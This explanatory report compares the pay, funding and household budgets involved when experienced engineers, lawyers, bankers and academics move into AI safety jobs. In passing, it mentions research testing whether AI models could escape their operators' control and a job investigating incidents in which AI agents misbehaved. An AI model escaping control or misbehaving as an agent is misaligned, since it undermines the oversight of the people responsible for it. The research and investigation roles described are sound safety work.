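# Pay cuts and financial constraints for experienced professionals moving into AI safety work

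## Employers, pay packages and the people who switch

AI safety work aims to reduce serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, and includes research, engineering, policy, operations and communications. Some people test whether a new AI model could help a novice build a weapon or could escape its operators' control. Others draft rules for the companies that build such models, or handle hiring, budgets and publicity. The field is small, with between 1,100 and a few thousand people working on AI's most extreme risks, according to the essay *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*. Engineers, lawyers, financiers and senior academics who join in mid-career often give up income to do so. How much they give up depends on their new employer and on how much of their old pay came in forms other than salary.

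### Who pays for the work

Outside companies and governments, most of the work happens at safety nonprofits, meaning those whose main purpose is AI safety. They depend on donations, mostly from a few very rich people. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI grantmaking put commitments to technical safety, security and training new people at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. The thirteen funders in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the grantmaking platform Manifund, expect to give a total of about $1.85 billion in 2026, including some double counting, with more than half coming from Coefficient.

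Research nonprofits run experiments on AI systems or collect data about them. METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Large grants to such groups now tend to last two or three years. Coefficient recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Funders* page shows $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, about a third of the $68 million. Most American employment contracts are open-ended and either side can end them at short notice, so the grant's end date is a better guide to job security than the contract.

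Policy nonprofits rely on many of the same donors, sometimes with shorter grants. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, due in January 2026, offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. These groups propose rules for AI companies, so their independence matters a good deal. According to Manifund, Astralis, a foundation that funds several of them, refuses money from governments, the major AI companies and those companies' staff.

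Taxpayers fund the government institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science and technology department, according to its *Careers* page. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, it advertised a fixed-term post of 12 to 24 months. In a later advert, *Cyber Security researcher*, it wanted people who could stay for at least 24 months. It may also hire a small number of specialists without open competition, which the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes as a way to obtain scarce skills "for a fixed period". The American counterpart, CAISI, has recruited security researchers on appointments that it may extend up to four years without a new competition. These appointments may start with a one-year trial. By the end of September 2026 the centre had become CAISSI, and none of its six teams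 was hiring.

Universities generally pay their permanent professors from their own budgets and use outside grants to pay the research staff around them. Ohio State's *Event Recap* lists a $500,000 award for AI safety research to three of its academics from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. A 2026 call for work on the safety of interacting AI systems, which Schmidt Sciences ran with Google DeepMind and others, offered up to $1 million over one or two years. Researchers paid from such grants can rarely count on a contract that lasts longer than the grant. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has advertised a 12-month research software post. A senior academic who leaves a tenured chair for such a post gives up job security as well as pay.

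Frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind get their money from investors, parent companies and customers. Their safety staff are generally ordinary employees on open-ended contracts, and they receive stock whose value depends on how well the company does.

Some people have no employer during the move. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people for the field, awards *Career Transition Grants* of $20,000 to $200,000 to individuals who will work full-time on entering it. So far it has made 84 grants, averaging about $63,000. BlueDot agrees the length of each grant with the recipient. Recipients are not BlueDot employees, so they must handle their own pensions and tax. If they find a full-time job, they must return any remaining money.

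### How a pay package is built

Total compensation is the sum of a year's base salary, bonus, shares and employer pension contributions. Base salary is the fixed cash pay in a contract. A bonus is extra cash, usually yearly, that depends on the results of the worker or the firm. Many technology companies also promise employees a block of shares and hand it over in instalments, commonly across four years. Each instalment "vests" when it becomes the employee's property, and an employee who resigns normally loses any unvested shares.

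As an invented example, suppose an engineer can choose between two jobs, each with a base salary of $200,000. One is at a lab that has also promised shares worth $2.4 million, vesting in equal parts over four years.

| Yearly value | Safety nonprofit | Frontier lab |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base salary | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Bonus | $0 | $30,000 |
| Shares | $0 | $600,000 |
| Employer's pension contribution | $16,000 | $8,000 |
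| **Total compensation** | **$216,000** | **$838,000** |

The lab job is worth nearly four times as much as the nonprofit job. An engineer who leaves the lab for the nonprofit takes a 74% pay cut, measured by total compensation, but cash pay before tax falls by only 13%, from $230,000 to $200,000. The effect on a household depends on whether it relies on selling shares. A family that pays its mortgage out of salary and doesn't sell its shares may barely notice the move in an ordinary month, while one that planned to sell shares each year to cover school fees will notice at once.

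The shares are also the least certain part of the package. If the lab's stock loses half its value, the package falls to $538,000, about two and a half times the nonprofit's. Employees of an unlisted company may be unable to sell their shares until the company arranges a sale, so they can be wealthy on paper and still lack the cash for a house deposit.

A nonprofit has no owners, so it can't give employees shares. On its *Careers* page, METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", along with insurance, 21 weeks of parental leave and matching retirement contributions of up to 8% of salary. For many applicants this would be a raise, but the package doesn't include equity, which is the largest item in the table.

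In a July 2026 advert, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, the UK's AI Security Institute offered an employer pension contribution of 28.97%, far above METR's 8% match. But the institute splits technical pay into a base salary and a "technical allowance", and it pays the contribution only on the base. For someone on £125,000, of which £74,605 is base, the contribution is about £21,600, or 17% of the full salary, which is still generous. Applying 28.97% to the full salary would overstate the contribution by about £14,600 a year.

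### Effective altruism and its habits about pay

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement of people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. It took shape in the late 2000s, and its members compare causes by how much good an extra dollar or year of work would do in each. Many came to rank AI among the most pressing causes, and the movement founded or funded many of the AI safety nonprofits. Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007. The Long-Term Future Fund, which for years gave small grants to individuals and new projects, began in 2017 inside the Centre for Effective Altruism.

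This way of thinking helped hold salaries down. Donors who judge a charity by the good it does per dollar treat payroll as a cost like any other. Many members of the movement pledge a tenth of their income to charity, and some practise earning to give, which means keeping a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. To someone with those habits, accepting $30,000 less from a charity looks much like drawing the full salary and donating $30,000 back. The field also hired many of its early staff from universities, where people compare an offer with a postdoctoral stipend rather than a law partner's income. Donors had less to give in those years too, so it is hard to say how much of the low pay came from conviction and how much from small budgets.

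Budgets are less tight than they were. Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to plan for "higher salaries to compete for top talent", though people in the field still dispute whether modest pay screens out uncommitted applicants or competent ones. Money still limits even well-known groups. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that fundraising constrains its recruiting to some degree, given what AI companies now offer.

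### The people who switch, and why the field wants them

The professionals discussed here have roughly ten or more years of work experience and are moving into research, engineering, policy, operations or management roles in AI safety. Those interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next* averaged 15 years of experience, in fields as different as healthcare, law and software.

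Employers want experienced professionals mainly because organisations are growing faster than they can find people to run them. Kairos, a nonprofit that brings newcomers into the field, raised $50 million to fund two years of work, doubled its staff in six months and plans to double again in the next six. Organisations growing that fast need people who have managed a budget and dismissed someone before. *Scaling organisations making AI go well* reports two surveys in which organisations had the most trouble filling senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer or chief of staff. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports a shortage of experienced political operators and grantmakers.

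Experience matters less in some of these jobs than in others. A commenter on Coefficient's 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, asked whether the foundation really wanted people with six or more years of experience. The post's author replied that recent graduates had often done well as generalist grantmakers, but that a team can absorb only so many of them before it needs more experienced managers. The same is probably true of any nonprofit that has grown quickly by hiring young staff.

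People disagree about how much preparation experienced professionals need, and someone has to pay for each extra month of it. Several participants in the discussions behind *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline* thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist roles within weeks, whereas judgment and outside contacts take years to build. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests even less preparation, about a week of reading and a weekend workshop. One commenter on that proposal doubted that this would be enough for roles outside operations.

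Senior people are in short supply, but that doesn't make an offer quick or likely at any particular employer. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post, and one senior applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

### Lower income, a gap in income and lost assets

People who discuss the cost of switching often confuse three financial problems. The engineer in the example would face each one separately if she left the lab halfway through her four-year share grant, studied for six months without pay, and then joined the nonprofit.

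Her income is permanently lower by $30,000 a year in cash, plus any further shares the lab would have granted her. Savings can soften the loss for a while, but the household eventually has to live on the new salary. That salary therefore has to cover the household minimum, the lowest yearly income at which the family can meet its commitments and still save the least it finds acceptable.

She has no salary during the six months of study, so her savings matter more than her pay at this stage. If her household spends $10,000 a month and has no other earnings, she needs $60,000 in accessible savings before she resigns. Runway is the number of months a household can cover its spending without its main salary. Even someone whose new job pays more than the old one can run out of money before the first payday.

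By resigning, she also gives up $1.2 million in unvested shares. This loss happens once, on a date she partly controls, and waiting a few weeks for the next instalment to vest can reduce it by a large sum. The 74% pay cut already includes $600,000 a year in shares, and for the first two years after she resigns these are the same shares she forfeited, so they should be counted in either the yearly comparison or the list of lost assets, but not both.

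Each problem needs its own remedy. A transition grant covers the unpaid gap between jobs and stops when the new job starts, as BlueDot's rule about returning unspent money makes explicit. It doesn't help someone whose new salary is too low to cover the mortgage. A higher salary would help with the mortgage but arrives too late for the gap, and only something like a signing payment from the new employer would replace the forfeited shares. Short contracts can also bring the gap back. A researcher on a 12-month contract who expects the next search to take eight months has to start looking in the fifth month of the job, or keep enough savings to go without pay again.

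## How large the pay cut is from technology, law, finance and academia

A pay cut is the fall in total compensation as a share of what the old job paid:

pay cut = 1 − (new total compensation ÷ old total compensation)

A lawyer who goes from $600,000 to $150,000 takes a 75% pay cut (1 − 150,000/600,000). A negative result means a raise. To get back to $600,000 later, the same lawyer would need a 300% raise. This matters to anyone who thinks of the move as a two-year experiment.

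Tax softens the fall. Imagine a simple system that takes 20% of the first $100,000 a person earns and 40% of everything above it. An engineer on $400,000 pays $140,000, an average rate of 35%, and keeps $260,000. On $200,000 she pays $60,000, an average rate of 30%, and keeps $140,000. Her gross pay has halved, but her take-home pay has fallen by 46%. If t stands for the average tax rate on each salary, then

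after-tax cut = 1 − [new pay × (1 − t on new pay)] ÷ [old pay × (1 − t on old pay)]

A progressive tax takes a smaller share of a lower salary, so the percentage pay cut is smaller after tax than before tax. The two percentages would be equal under a flat tax.

The difference can be larger than in this example. In England, workers lose £1 of their tax-free allowance for every £2 they earn above £100,000, so income between £100,000 and £125,140 is effectively taxed at 60%. Someone who drops from the top of that band to the bottom takes a 20% gross cut but loses only about 12% of take-home pay, after income tax and National Insurance. For the very well paid, tax does little to reduce the cut. Under the simple system above, a fall from $1.4 million to $150,000 is a cut of 89% before tax and 87% after it. All cuts below are before tax.

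### What safety employers offer

METR's pay is high for a charity. Its 2026 advert for *Member of Technical Staff*, which merged separate openings for research engineers, scientists and team leads, lists pay of about $286,000 to $503,000. Security specialists can earn more. *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* pays $402,048 to $578,583 and involves spending up to several weeks at a time inside a frontier lab, investigating incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. *Platform Engineer, Application Security* pays $328,000 to $579,000 for someone with at least seven years in security or software.

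An experienced engineer doesn't necessarily need a background in AI safety to get one of these jobs. METR's job feed lists a cloud infrastructure post at $285,548 to $428,581 that requires eight years of experience with cloud systems, with knowledge of AI safety only among the "nice to haves". A general application form from 2023, still in the feed, describes METR's pay as "competitive with Bay Area tech roles (excluding equity)".

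Salaries at other technical nonprofits differ from METR's, and from each other, by hundreds of thousands of dollars. The *Redwood Research* page on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, lists two kinds of researcher at $350,000 to $850,000. Transluce, a laboratory that builds public tools for understanding AI systems, offers $250,000 to $500,000 in its *Research Scientist/Research Engineer* advert. The research institute FAR.AI pays much less, offering $150,000 to $250,000 in its *Senior Research Engineer* advert. It explicitly invites experienced software engineers who want to move into safety research. The Center for AI Safety, which combines research with advocacy, offers $170,000 to $220,000 in its *Research Scientist* advert.

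The bottom of Redwood's range is $100,000 above the top of FAR.AI's. The jobs differ, and a software engineer with no research record is more likely to be a candidate for FAR.AI's post than for Redwood's. But pay varies so much between nonprofits that "nonprofit pay" isn't much use as a category. An engineer who rules out the whole sector because of one offer may be ruling out jobs that pay twice as much.

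Operations staff at the technical nonprofits also receive the higher pay. METR offers $285,000 to $335,000 for a *Director of Operations*. Redwood offers $200,000 to $250,000 for a people operations lead and $250,000 to $300,000 for an IT systems administrator, a post open to people with as little as one year of experience. In September 2026, Transluce advertised a *People Operations Manager* post at $150,000 to $200,000.

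Policy nonprofits pay far less, even for senior people. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works mostly on American policy, offers $71,000 to $100,000 for a researcher and $101,000 to $200,000 for a senior researcher (*Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher*). Its *Policy Director* post, based in Washington, pays $141,000 to $180,000, which is less than Redwood offers its IT administrator. In operations, IAPS's *Special Projects Manager/(Senior) Associate* post pays up to $165,000 for a manager with at least five years of experience.

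GovAI's *Research Fellow* lists typical salaries of £84,000 to £103,500 in London and $134,500 to $170,000 in Washington, plus a 10% employer pension contribution, for research fellows at GovAI, which studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. The most natural destination for a lawyer is the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). LawAI's *Research Scholar* lists a one-year position paying $100,000 to $140,000, or $125,000 to $175,000 for a senior scholar. LawAI also offers longer-term fellowships, which pay senior fellows $121,000 to $154,000. A lawyer at the top of both senior ranges would therefore give up $21,000 a year by choosing the longer-term position.

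The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sets technical pay by level. Its advert for *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, which closed in September 2026, lists levels 3 to 7, with most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. The institute pays its 28.97% pension contribution only on the base part of the salary, so total compensation requires a separate calculation for each level.

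| Level | Salary | Base part of salary | Employer's pension contribution | Total compensation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £11,500 | £76,500–£86,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £13,700 | £98,700–£108,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £17,900 | £122,900–£132,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £21,600 | £146,600–£156,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £21,600 | £166,600 |

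The base part can change while the headline salary stays the same. UK AISI's June 2026 advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, lists the same salary ranges as in August, but with base parts around £3,000 lower. Between June and August, the institute in effect gave each level a raise of roughly £800 to £1,000 a year, all of it in pension contributions.

UK AISI's salaries are good by the standards of British public research. In June 2026 The Alan Turing Institute offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a two-year post studying how attackers could use AI, which requires practical experience in offensive security. UK AISI's lowest salary is £13,500 above the top of that range. But American nonprofits pay much more. At $1.30 to the pound, UK AISI's highest salary is about $188,500, nearly $100,000 less than the lowest figure METR advertises for technical staff.

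### What people earn before they move

The best-known pay data for engineers at large technology companies come from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own packages. The Interview Guys' *Google Salary Levels in 2026*, which draws on Levels.fyi, gives medians at Google of about $380,000 for senior engineers and more than $500,000 for staff engineers, the next grade up. Design Gurus' *What are the salary levels at Google?* gives a median of $504,632 for staff engineers and more than $700,000 for the grade above. InterviewPal's *Google Software Engineer Salaries*, which uses a separate set of self-reported figures, gives higher averages of $427,000 for senior engineers and $590,000 for staff engineers.

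All of these figures depend on who chooses to report their pay, and the gap between the datasets is a fair measure of how reliable they are. They agree closely enough to put total pay at around $400,000 for a senior engineer at Google and above $500,000 for a staff engineer. In InterviewPal's data, a senior engineer gets about $230,000 in base salary, $40,000 in bonus and $176,000 in stock. Google's shares are publicly traded, so the engineer can sell them the day they vest, which makes them much closer to cash than shares in an unlisted company.

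The median base salary offered to software engineers at venture-backed startups is $200,000, up 25% since 2022, according to Levels.fyi data reported in *As AI threatens to replace tech jobs, startups are desperate* (Fore, 2026). Startup engineers usually get shares or options too, but many of those end up worthless. For an engineer earning the median, FAR.AI's offer is about the same in cash, and METR's lowest technical salary is 43% higher.

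Large American law firms publish what they pay associates, the salaried lawyers below partner, and set that pay by the year each lawyer finished law school. In June 2026 the New York firm Milbank raised base pay to $235,000 for the newest associates and $455,000 for the class of 2018, according to the memo reproduced in Above the Law's *2026 Salary Announcement* (2026). Milbank then added a special summer bonus of $25,000 for the class of 2021 and earlier, according to TaxProf Blog's *After Raising Associate Salaries, Milbank Announces Summer Bonuses* (2026). Associates also receive a year-end bonus, which for 2025 was $115,000 for the most senior class at Milbank and its rival Cravath, according to the ABA Journal. If Milbank repeats that bonus in 2026, an associate eight years out of law school will earn $595,000.

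Not every firm pays this much. Larson Maddox's *What The 2026 Big Law Salary Scale Misses* (2026) notes that in early November 2026, Cravath's careers page still listed a top base salary of $420,000 and the firm hadn't publicly confirmed that it would match Milbank. Lawyers in government, small firms and most company legal departments earn far less than those at either firm.

Partners earn even more, although surveys of their pay are older and less precise. The recruiter Major, Lindsey & Africa found that partners at the 200 largest American firms earned an average of $1.4 million in 2023, and $2.3 million in New York, according to The Global Legal Post's *AmLaw 200 partner pay hits record $1.4m* (2024). More than 1,700 people answered the survey, according to Major, Lindsey & Africa's *Law Firm Partner Compensation Increases by 26% Since 2022* (2024). The average combines equity partners,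 who own a share of the firm, with non-equity partners, who earn much less. JD Journal's *New Report Reveals Partner Compensation Trends Across Firm Sizes* (2025) puts the median for equity partners near $1.9 million and the average for non-equity partners at about $558,000. Those figures come from another recruiter's report, which repeats the $1.4 million average and the 26% rise and so may partly reuse the earlier survey. If the non-equity figure is right, a typical partner without equity earns slightly less than a senior associate at Milbank.

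An equity partner's $1.4 million is worth somewhat less than a $1.4 million salary, because partners usually put their own capital into the firm, and they pay for their own pensions and the employer's share of payroll taxes.

The pay cut from finance is harder to state as a single figure than the cut from law, because a bonus can exceed the salary in a good year and disappear in a bad one. Pay also varies widely between jobs. A director at an investment bank may earn several times as much as a finance manager at an ordinary company who has the same degree. The fair comparison is with average pay over several years, since using the best recent year overstates the cut and using the worst understates it. For example, a hypothetical bank director with a salary of $300,000 and a bonus that has averaged $400,000 would measure the cut from $700,000.

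University pay is lower and steadier, but the stated salary can leave out a good part of it. Many American professors have nine-month contracts and earn extra over the summer from research grants, teaching or consulting, while a nonprofit's salary covers twelve months. For a hypothetical professor with a $150,000 nine-month salary and $30,000 of summer pay, the figure to compare with a nonprofit salary is therefore $180,000. Pay also varies a lot by field, and universities tend to pay more in business, law, medicine and computer science than in philosophy or history.

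### Four moves compared

In the table below, a staff engineer from Google joins FAR.AI as a senior research engineer, and a senior associate from Milbank becomes a senior research scholar at LawAI. The bank director takes METR's operations post. The professor takes the job advertised in FAR.AI's *Research Lead* posting, which pays $170,000 to $270,000 for directing a team and its research agenda. The engineer's and lawyer's old pay is based on the data above, while the banker's and professor's is invented. The table leaves out pensions for both the old and new jobs because the figures for Google and Milbank don't include them.

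| Old job | Old yearly pay | New job | Posted pay | Cut at the midpoint | Cut across the range |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff engineer, large technology company | $505,000 | Senior research engineer | $150,000–$250,000 | 60% | 50% to 70% |
| Senior associate, large law firm | $595,000 | Senior legal researcher | $125,000–$175,000 | 75% | 71% to 79% |
| Director, investment bank | $700,000 | Director of operations | $285,000–$335,000 | 56% | 52% to 59% |
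| Full professor, United States | $180,000 | Research team lead | $170,000–$270,000 | 22% raise | 6% cut to 50% raise |

The change in the engineer's pay depends mostly on the employer. If METR hired her for its application security post instead, she would take a 10% cut at the $453,500 midpoint of the salary range, a 35% cut at the bottom and get a 15% raise at the top. She would need security experience that many staff engineers lack. She could also apply for a management post such as FAR.AI's *Head of Engineering (Research)*, which pays $200,000 to $350,000, a 46% cut for her at the midpoint. FAR.AI expects most candidates to have managed technical teams for more than three years, and it discourages people who want equity or "value compensation above all else".

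A senior engineer at Google, one grade lower, who earns $380,000 would get a raise of about 4% at the midpoint of METR's range for technical staff. Even the bottom of that range, a base salary of $286,000, is more than InterviewPal's figure of $270,000 for a senior engineer's salary and bonus, though the engineer would give up stock.

Lawyers do not have this option, because the best-paid safety nonprofits mainly hire technical and operations staff. A first-year associate at Milbank has a base salary of $235,000, which is $60,000 more than the top of LawAI's range for senior scholars. The loss grows with every year at the firm. Associates from the class of 2021 and earlier classes have base salaries more than double LawAI's maximum, so they would lose more than half their income even before counting bonuses. A partner earning the survey average of $1.4 million would take a cut of about 89%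 at the midpoint of LawAI's senior range.

LawAI will pay more to candidates with exceptional qualifications, such as a decade in federal agencies, experience advising Congress on technology policy, academic research in administrative law, or experience drafting model legislation. A partner who has spent twenty years on mergers has none of these qualifications, and might earn more in a leadership or operations post at a technical nonprofit. As METR's director of operations, the partner would still take a 78% cut from $1.4 million but would earn about twice as much as a senior scholar.

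The banker's result depends the most on the income assumed for the old job. If he had earned $400,000, METR's operations job would be a 23% pay cut, and for a company finance manager earning $250,000 it would be a 24% raise. But an outsider can't count on getting such a job, because METR has only one director of operations. The special projects manager job at IAPS is closer to what many newcomers from finance might aim for. It pays $122,000 to $165,000, which would be a cut of 76% to 83% from the banker's originally assumed income. IAPS expects successful candidates to have strong experience in AI governance, reducing large-scale risks or policy, so he might need to do some unpaid or badly paid work before he could compete for the job.

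The professor would earn more in most cases, but counting pension contributions narrows the gain. If the university contributed 10% of the professor's $180,000 salary, the old total would be $198,000. FAR.AI doesn't mention a pension contribution in its adverts for the senior research engineer or the head of engineering. If it makes none for its research leads, the professor's raise at the midpoint falls from 22% to 11%. A policy job would probably mean a small loss. At GovAI in Washington, the top of the typical salary range is $170,000, which comes to $187,000 with a 10% pension contribution, a cut of about 6%.

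Whether a British academic takes a pay cut to join UK AISI depends on the level at which they enter. Suppose a professor earns £95,000 and the university adds 14.5% to a pension, for a total of about £108,800. A job in the middle of UK AISI's level 4 is worth £103,700 with the pension contribution, a cut of about 5%. The middle of level 5 is worth £127,900, a raise of about 18%. A professor whose skills are in philosophy or law may not qualify for the technical scale, because roughly 39% to 50% of the salary on that scale is an allowance for technical expertise.

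### Where advertised pay misleads

The top of an advertised salary range is often out of reach. UK AISI's June advert gave the usual range of £65,000 to £145,000, but the institute expected to hire at level 4, with level 5 possible for exceptional candidates. The realistic salary for most people was therefore £85,000 to £95,000, at least £50,000 below the top of the range. Few adverts state the expected level as openly as this one did, but applicants can ask about it before spending weeks on tests and interviews.

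Some employers also say they may pay above their advertised ranges. METR's advert for *Member of Technical Staff, Research* describes the listed range as base salary and leaves room for "paying much higher" for very experienced and exceptional researchers. FAR.AI has a similar clause. GovAI may be flexible when salary would otherwise stop a candidate from accepting, so someone with a mortgage and children has more reason to ask than an equally skilled candidate without those expenses. These clauses don't show how often anyone gets the extra money. American nonprofits report the pay of their best-paid staff in tax filings, which would be better evidence than adverts, but the filings for 2026 won't appear until after the year ends.

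Pay also varies by location. At the exchange rate in GovAI's advert, where £5,000 is about $6,500, its London range is $109,000 to $135,000, so a fellow in London earns about a fifth less than one in Washington. IAPS adds 10% for people in Washington or San Francisco and 5% for those in London, and its special projects ranges already include these supplements. METR prefers staff to work from its Berkeley office three to five days a week, and a family moving there from a cheaper area may only be able to afford a smaller house, even on a higher salary.

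Allowances can make a package look more generous than it is. LawAI reimburses up to $5,000 a year for professional development, $5,000 for mental health support and $2,500 for equipment. Most of this isn't income, since employees have to spend it on the stated purpose and might not otherwise have bought those things. But for parents who already pay for a nursery, GovAI's £5,000 childcare budget replaces money they would have spent anyway, and if it is tax-free, it is worth more to them than a £5,000 raise.

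Shares cause the biggest errors in comparing pay, and they are usually part of the old job's pay. The salary ranges in Google's job adverts cover base pay only, and The Interview Guys warn that people who confuse these with total compensation misjudge offers by six figures. An engineer who compares a Google advert with a METR advert would conclude that METR pays more, while one who compares METR's base salary with a Levels.fyi total might conclude that METR pays less. An engineer's own payslips and share statements for the past two or three years are a better guide to the old income than Google's adverts or Levels.fyi.

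## How mortgages, dependants and savings set a minimum income

Whether a household can live on a reduced salary depends on the minimum income it needs, not just on the size of the pay cut. A single renter may be able to accept an offer that a parent with a mortgage has to decline, even if both want the job equally.

### Calculating the household minimum

The calculation starts with the take-home pay the household needs and converts it into a salary before tax:

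household minimum = (housing + care + other commitments + least saving − partner's take-home pay) ÷ (1 − t)

Care includes nursery fees, after-school clubs and help for elderly or disabled relatives. Other commitments include food, energy, transport, insurance, local taxes and payments on other debts. Least saving is the smallest amount the household is willing to put aside each year for repairs, emergencies and old age. The letter t stands for the average tax rate on the minimum income, including social security contributions. Since t depends on that income, the easiest method is to try different salaries in an online tax calculator until the take-home pay matches the amount needed.

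Suppose a London nonprofit offers two people the same permanent job at £85,000, the bottom of UK AISI's level 4 and just above the bottom of GovAI's typical range. One is single and rents a flat. The other has two children, a partner who earns about £20,000 from part-time work, and a £400,000 mortgage with 25 years left. The couple pays 4.70% interest, the average rate on new British mortgages in October according to Financial News' *Average new mortgage rate rises to 4.70% in October* (2026). The budgets are hypothetical, but the tax is what each person would pay in England, before any pension contributions.

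| Yearly | Single renter | Couple with two children |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rent or mortgage | £21,600 | £27,200 |
| Childcare | £0 | £15,000 |
| Other commitments | £15,600 | £31,800 |
| Least saving | £6,000 | £8,000 |
| Partner's take-home pay | £0 | −£18,000 |
| **Take-home pay needed** | **£43,200** | **£64,000** |
| **Household minimum, before tax** | **£56,300** | **£92,100** |
| Take-home pay from the £85,000 job | £59,900 | £59,900 |
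| Left over or short | £16,700 left over | £4,100 short |

The renter could give a tenth of her gross salary to charity and still have about £8,000 to spare. The parent may care just as much about the work but still has to pay the mortgage and the nursery bill. The £8,000 of saving is the easiest of the couple's figures to cut. If they saved nothing, their minimum would fall to about £78,300 and they could take the job, but they would struggle to cover an unexpected bill such as a roof repair. It helps to settle the savings figure before an offer arrives, because an exciting offer makes it tempting to lower it.

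The size of a pay cut is a poor guide to who can accept a job, because the formula doesn't include the old salary. If the renter were a lawyer earning £250,000, she could take a 66% cut and manage comfortably. The parent's family couldn't afford even a 15% cut from a salary of £100,000.

The couple may be able to close or narrow the £4,100 gap. They keep 58p of each extra pound of salary at this level, so closing it through salary alone would take a £7,100 raise. The candidate could ask for that raise, which would bring the salary to £92,100, well inside GovAI's range. The partner could also work another day a week, if the extra pay exceeds the extra childcare costs. Extending the mortgage from 25 to 30 years would save about £2,300 a year but add roughly £66,000 in interest.

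Some costs change with salary. In England, parents of young children lose the funded nursery hours for working families once either parent earns more than £100,000. Someone whose salary drops from £130,000 to £85,000 may get those hours back, so a budget based on last year's bank statements would overstate the minimum income they need.

But higher mortgage costs can raise the minimum income. The 4.70% rate is the average new borrowers pay. *Two-year fixed mortgage rates approach 6% threshold* (Loc, 2026) reports that the average two-year fixed deal on the market in mid-October was 5.97%, up from 5.68% a month earlier. At 5.97%, the couple would pay £300 more a month and their household minimum would rise to about £98,400.

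The Bank of England expects borrowers to refinance about 7 million of Britain's roughly 9 million owner-occupier mortgages between June 2026 and December 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Projects Higher Payments for 6.5 Million Owner-Occupier Mortgages* (2026). Payments could rise on about 6.5 million of them, typically by £100 a month, and by more than £500 a month on about 400,000. An extra £500 a month would add more than £10,000 to the couple's minimum, so the date when a fixed deal ends matters almost as much as the salary on offer.

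Most American mortgages have a fixed rate for the whole term, which protects owners from rising rates as long as they stay. An engineer who sells a house to move near METR's Berkeley office has to take out a new loan at current rates, usually on a more expensive home.

### A year without a salary

The household minimum shows whether a family can live on the new job, but first the candidate has to get there. For someone who resigns to study and apply for jobs, runway is the better measure:

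runway in months = savings ÷ monthly shortfall

A household's monthly shortfall is its spending minus any income it still has. If both households stop saving during the gap, the renter is short £3,100 a month. The couple spends about £6,170 and the partner brings in £1,500, so they are short about £4,670. Over a year without the main salary, the shortfall comes to £37,200 for the renter and about £56,000 for the couple.

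Suppose each household has £40,000 in accessible savings and plans four months of courses, then four months on an unpaid project, then four months of applications. The renter has £2,800 left at the end of the year, less than a month's spending. The couple runs out of money in the ninth month, soon after sending the first applications.

In practice both should stop sooner, because someone who might need three months to find a job in their old profession has to keep three months' spending in reserve. For the couple that is £14,000, which cuts their usable runway from 8.6 months to 5.6. Americans who resign often also have to pay the full cost of their family's health insurance, including the share their employer used to cover.

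If the parent earned £2,330 a month after tax from freelance work, the shortfall would halve and the same £40,000 would last 17 months. A transition grant would have a similar effect.

Candidates mostly can't control how long their search takes. Successif, an organisation that advises professionals on moving into the field, has held more than 400 sessions with over 200 mid-career and senior people. It describes openings with hundreds of applicants, sometimes more than a thousand. One of its clients talked to about 100 people before finding a suitable job. Successif also lists guilt towards family and worries about money among the common difficulties.

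Successif also warns that some people spend too long on courses because studying feels safer than applying. Each extra month of study costs the couple in the example £4,670, so it makes sense to send some applications before resigning. Applying costs almost nothing, and the replies, or the lack of them, are useful information.

### Why a short post is worth less to a parent

If the £85,000 job is a 12-month fellowship and finding the next job takes four months after it ends, pay averages £63,750 a year over the 16 months. The renter needs £12,400 to live through the gap, which she can save from the £16,700 she has left over during the fellowship. The couple need about £18,700 but can't meet their budget even during the fellowship. If it paid £92,100, the couple's minimum, they would finish it with £8,000 of savings, enough for less than two months.

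The same arithmetic applies to LawAI's two kinds of senior post. At the top of both ranges, the one-year position pays $21,000 more, but a lawyer who expects more than about seven weeks without pay afterwards would average more per month in the longer-term fellowship. A lawyer with large savings might still prefer the one-year position, to test whether the work suits them.

Grant recipients and some fellows aren't employees, so they may have no sick pay or paid parental leave. That may never matter to a healthy single person, but a couple planning another child could lose months of income.

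Lenders also treat temporary income differently. Fannie Mae is a government-backed company that buys mortgages from American lenders, so its rules affect who can get a loan. Its *Selling Guide* generally lets a lender assume that income with no end date will continue, if the borrower has documented the required history of receiving it. If the income has an end date, the lender must document that it should continue for at least three years from the date of the loan.

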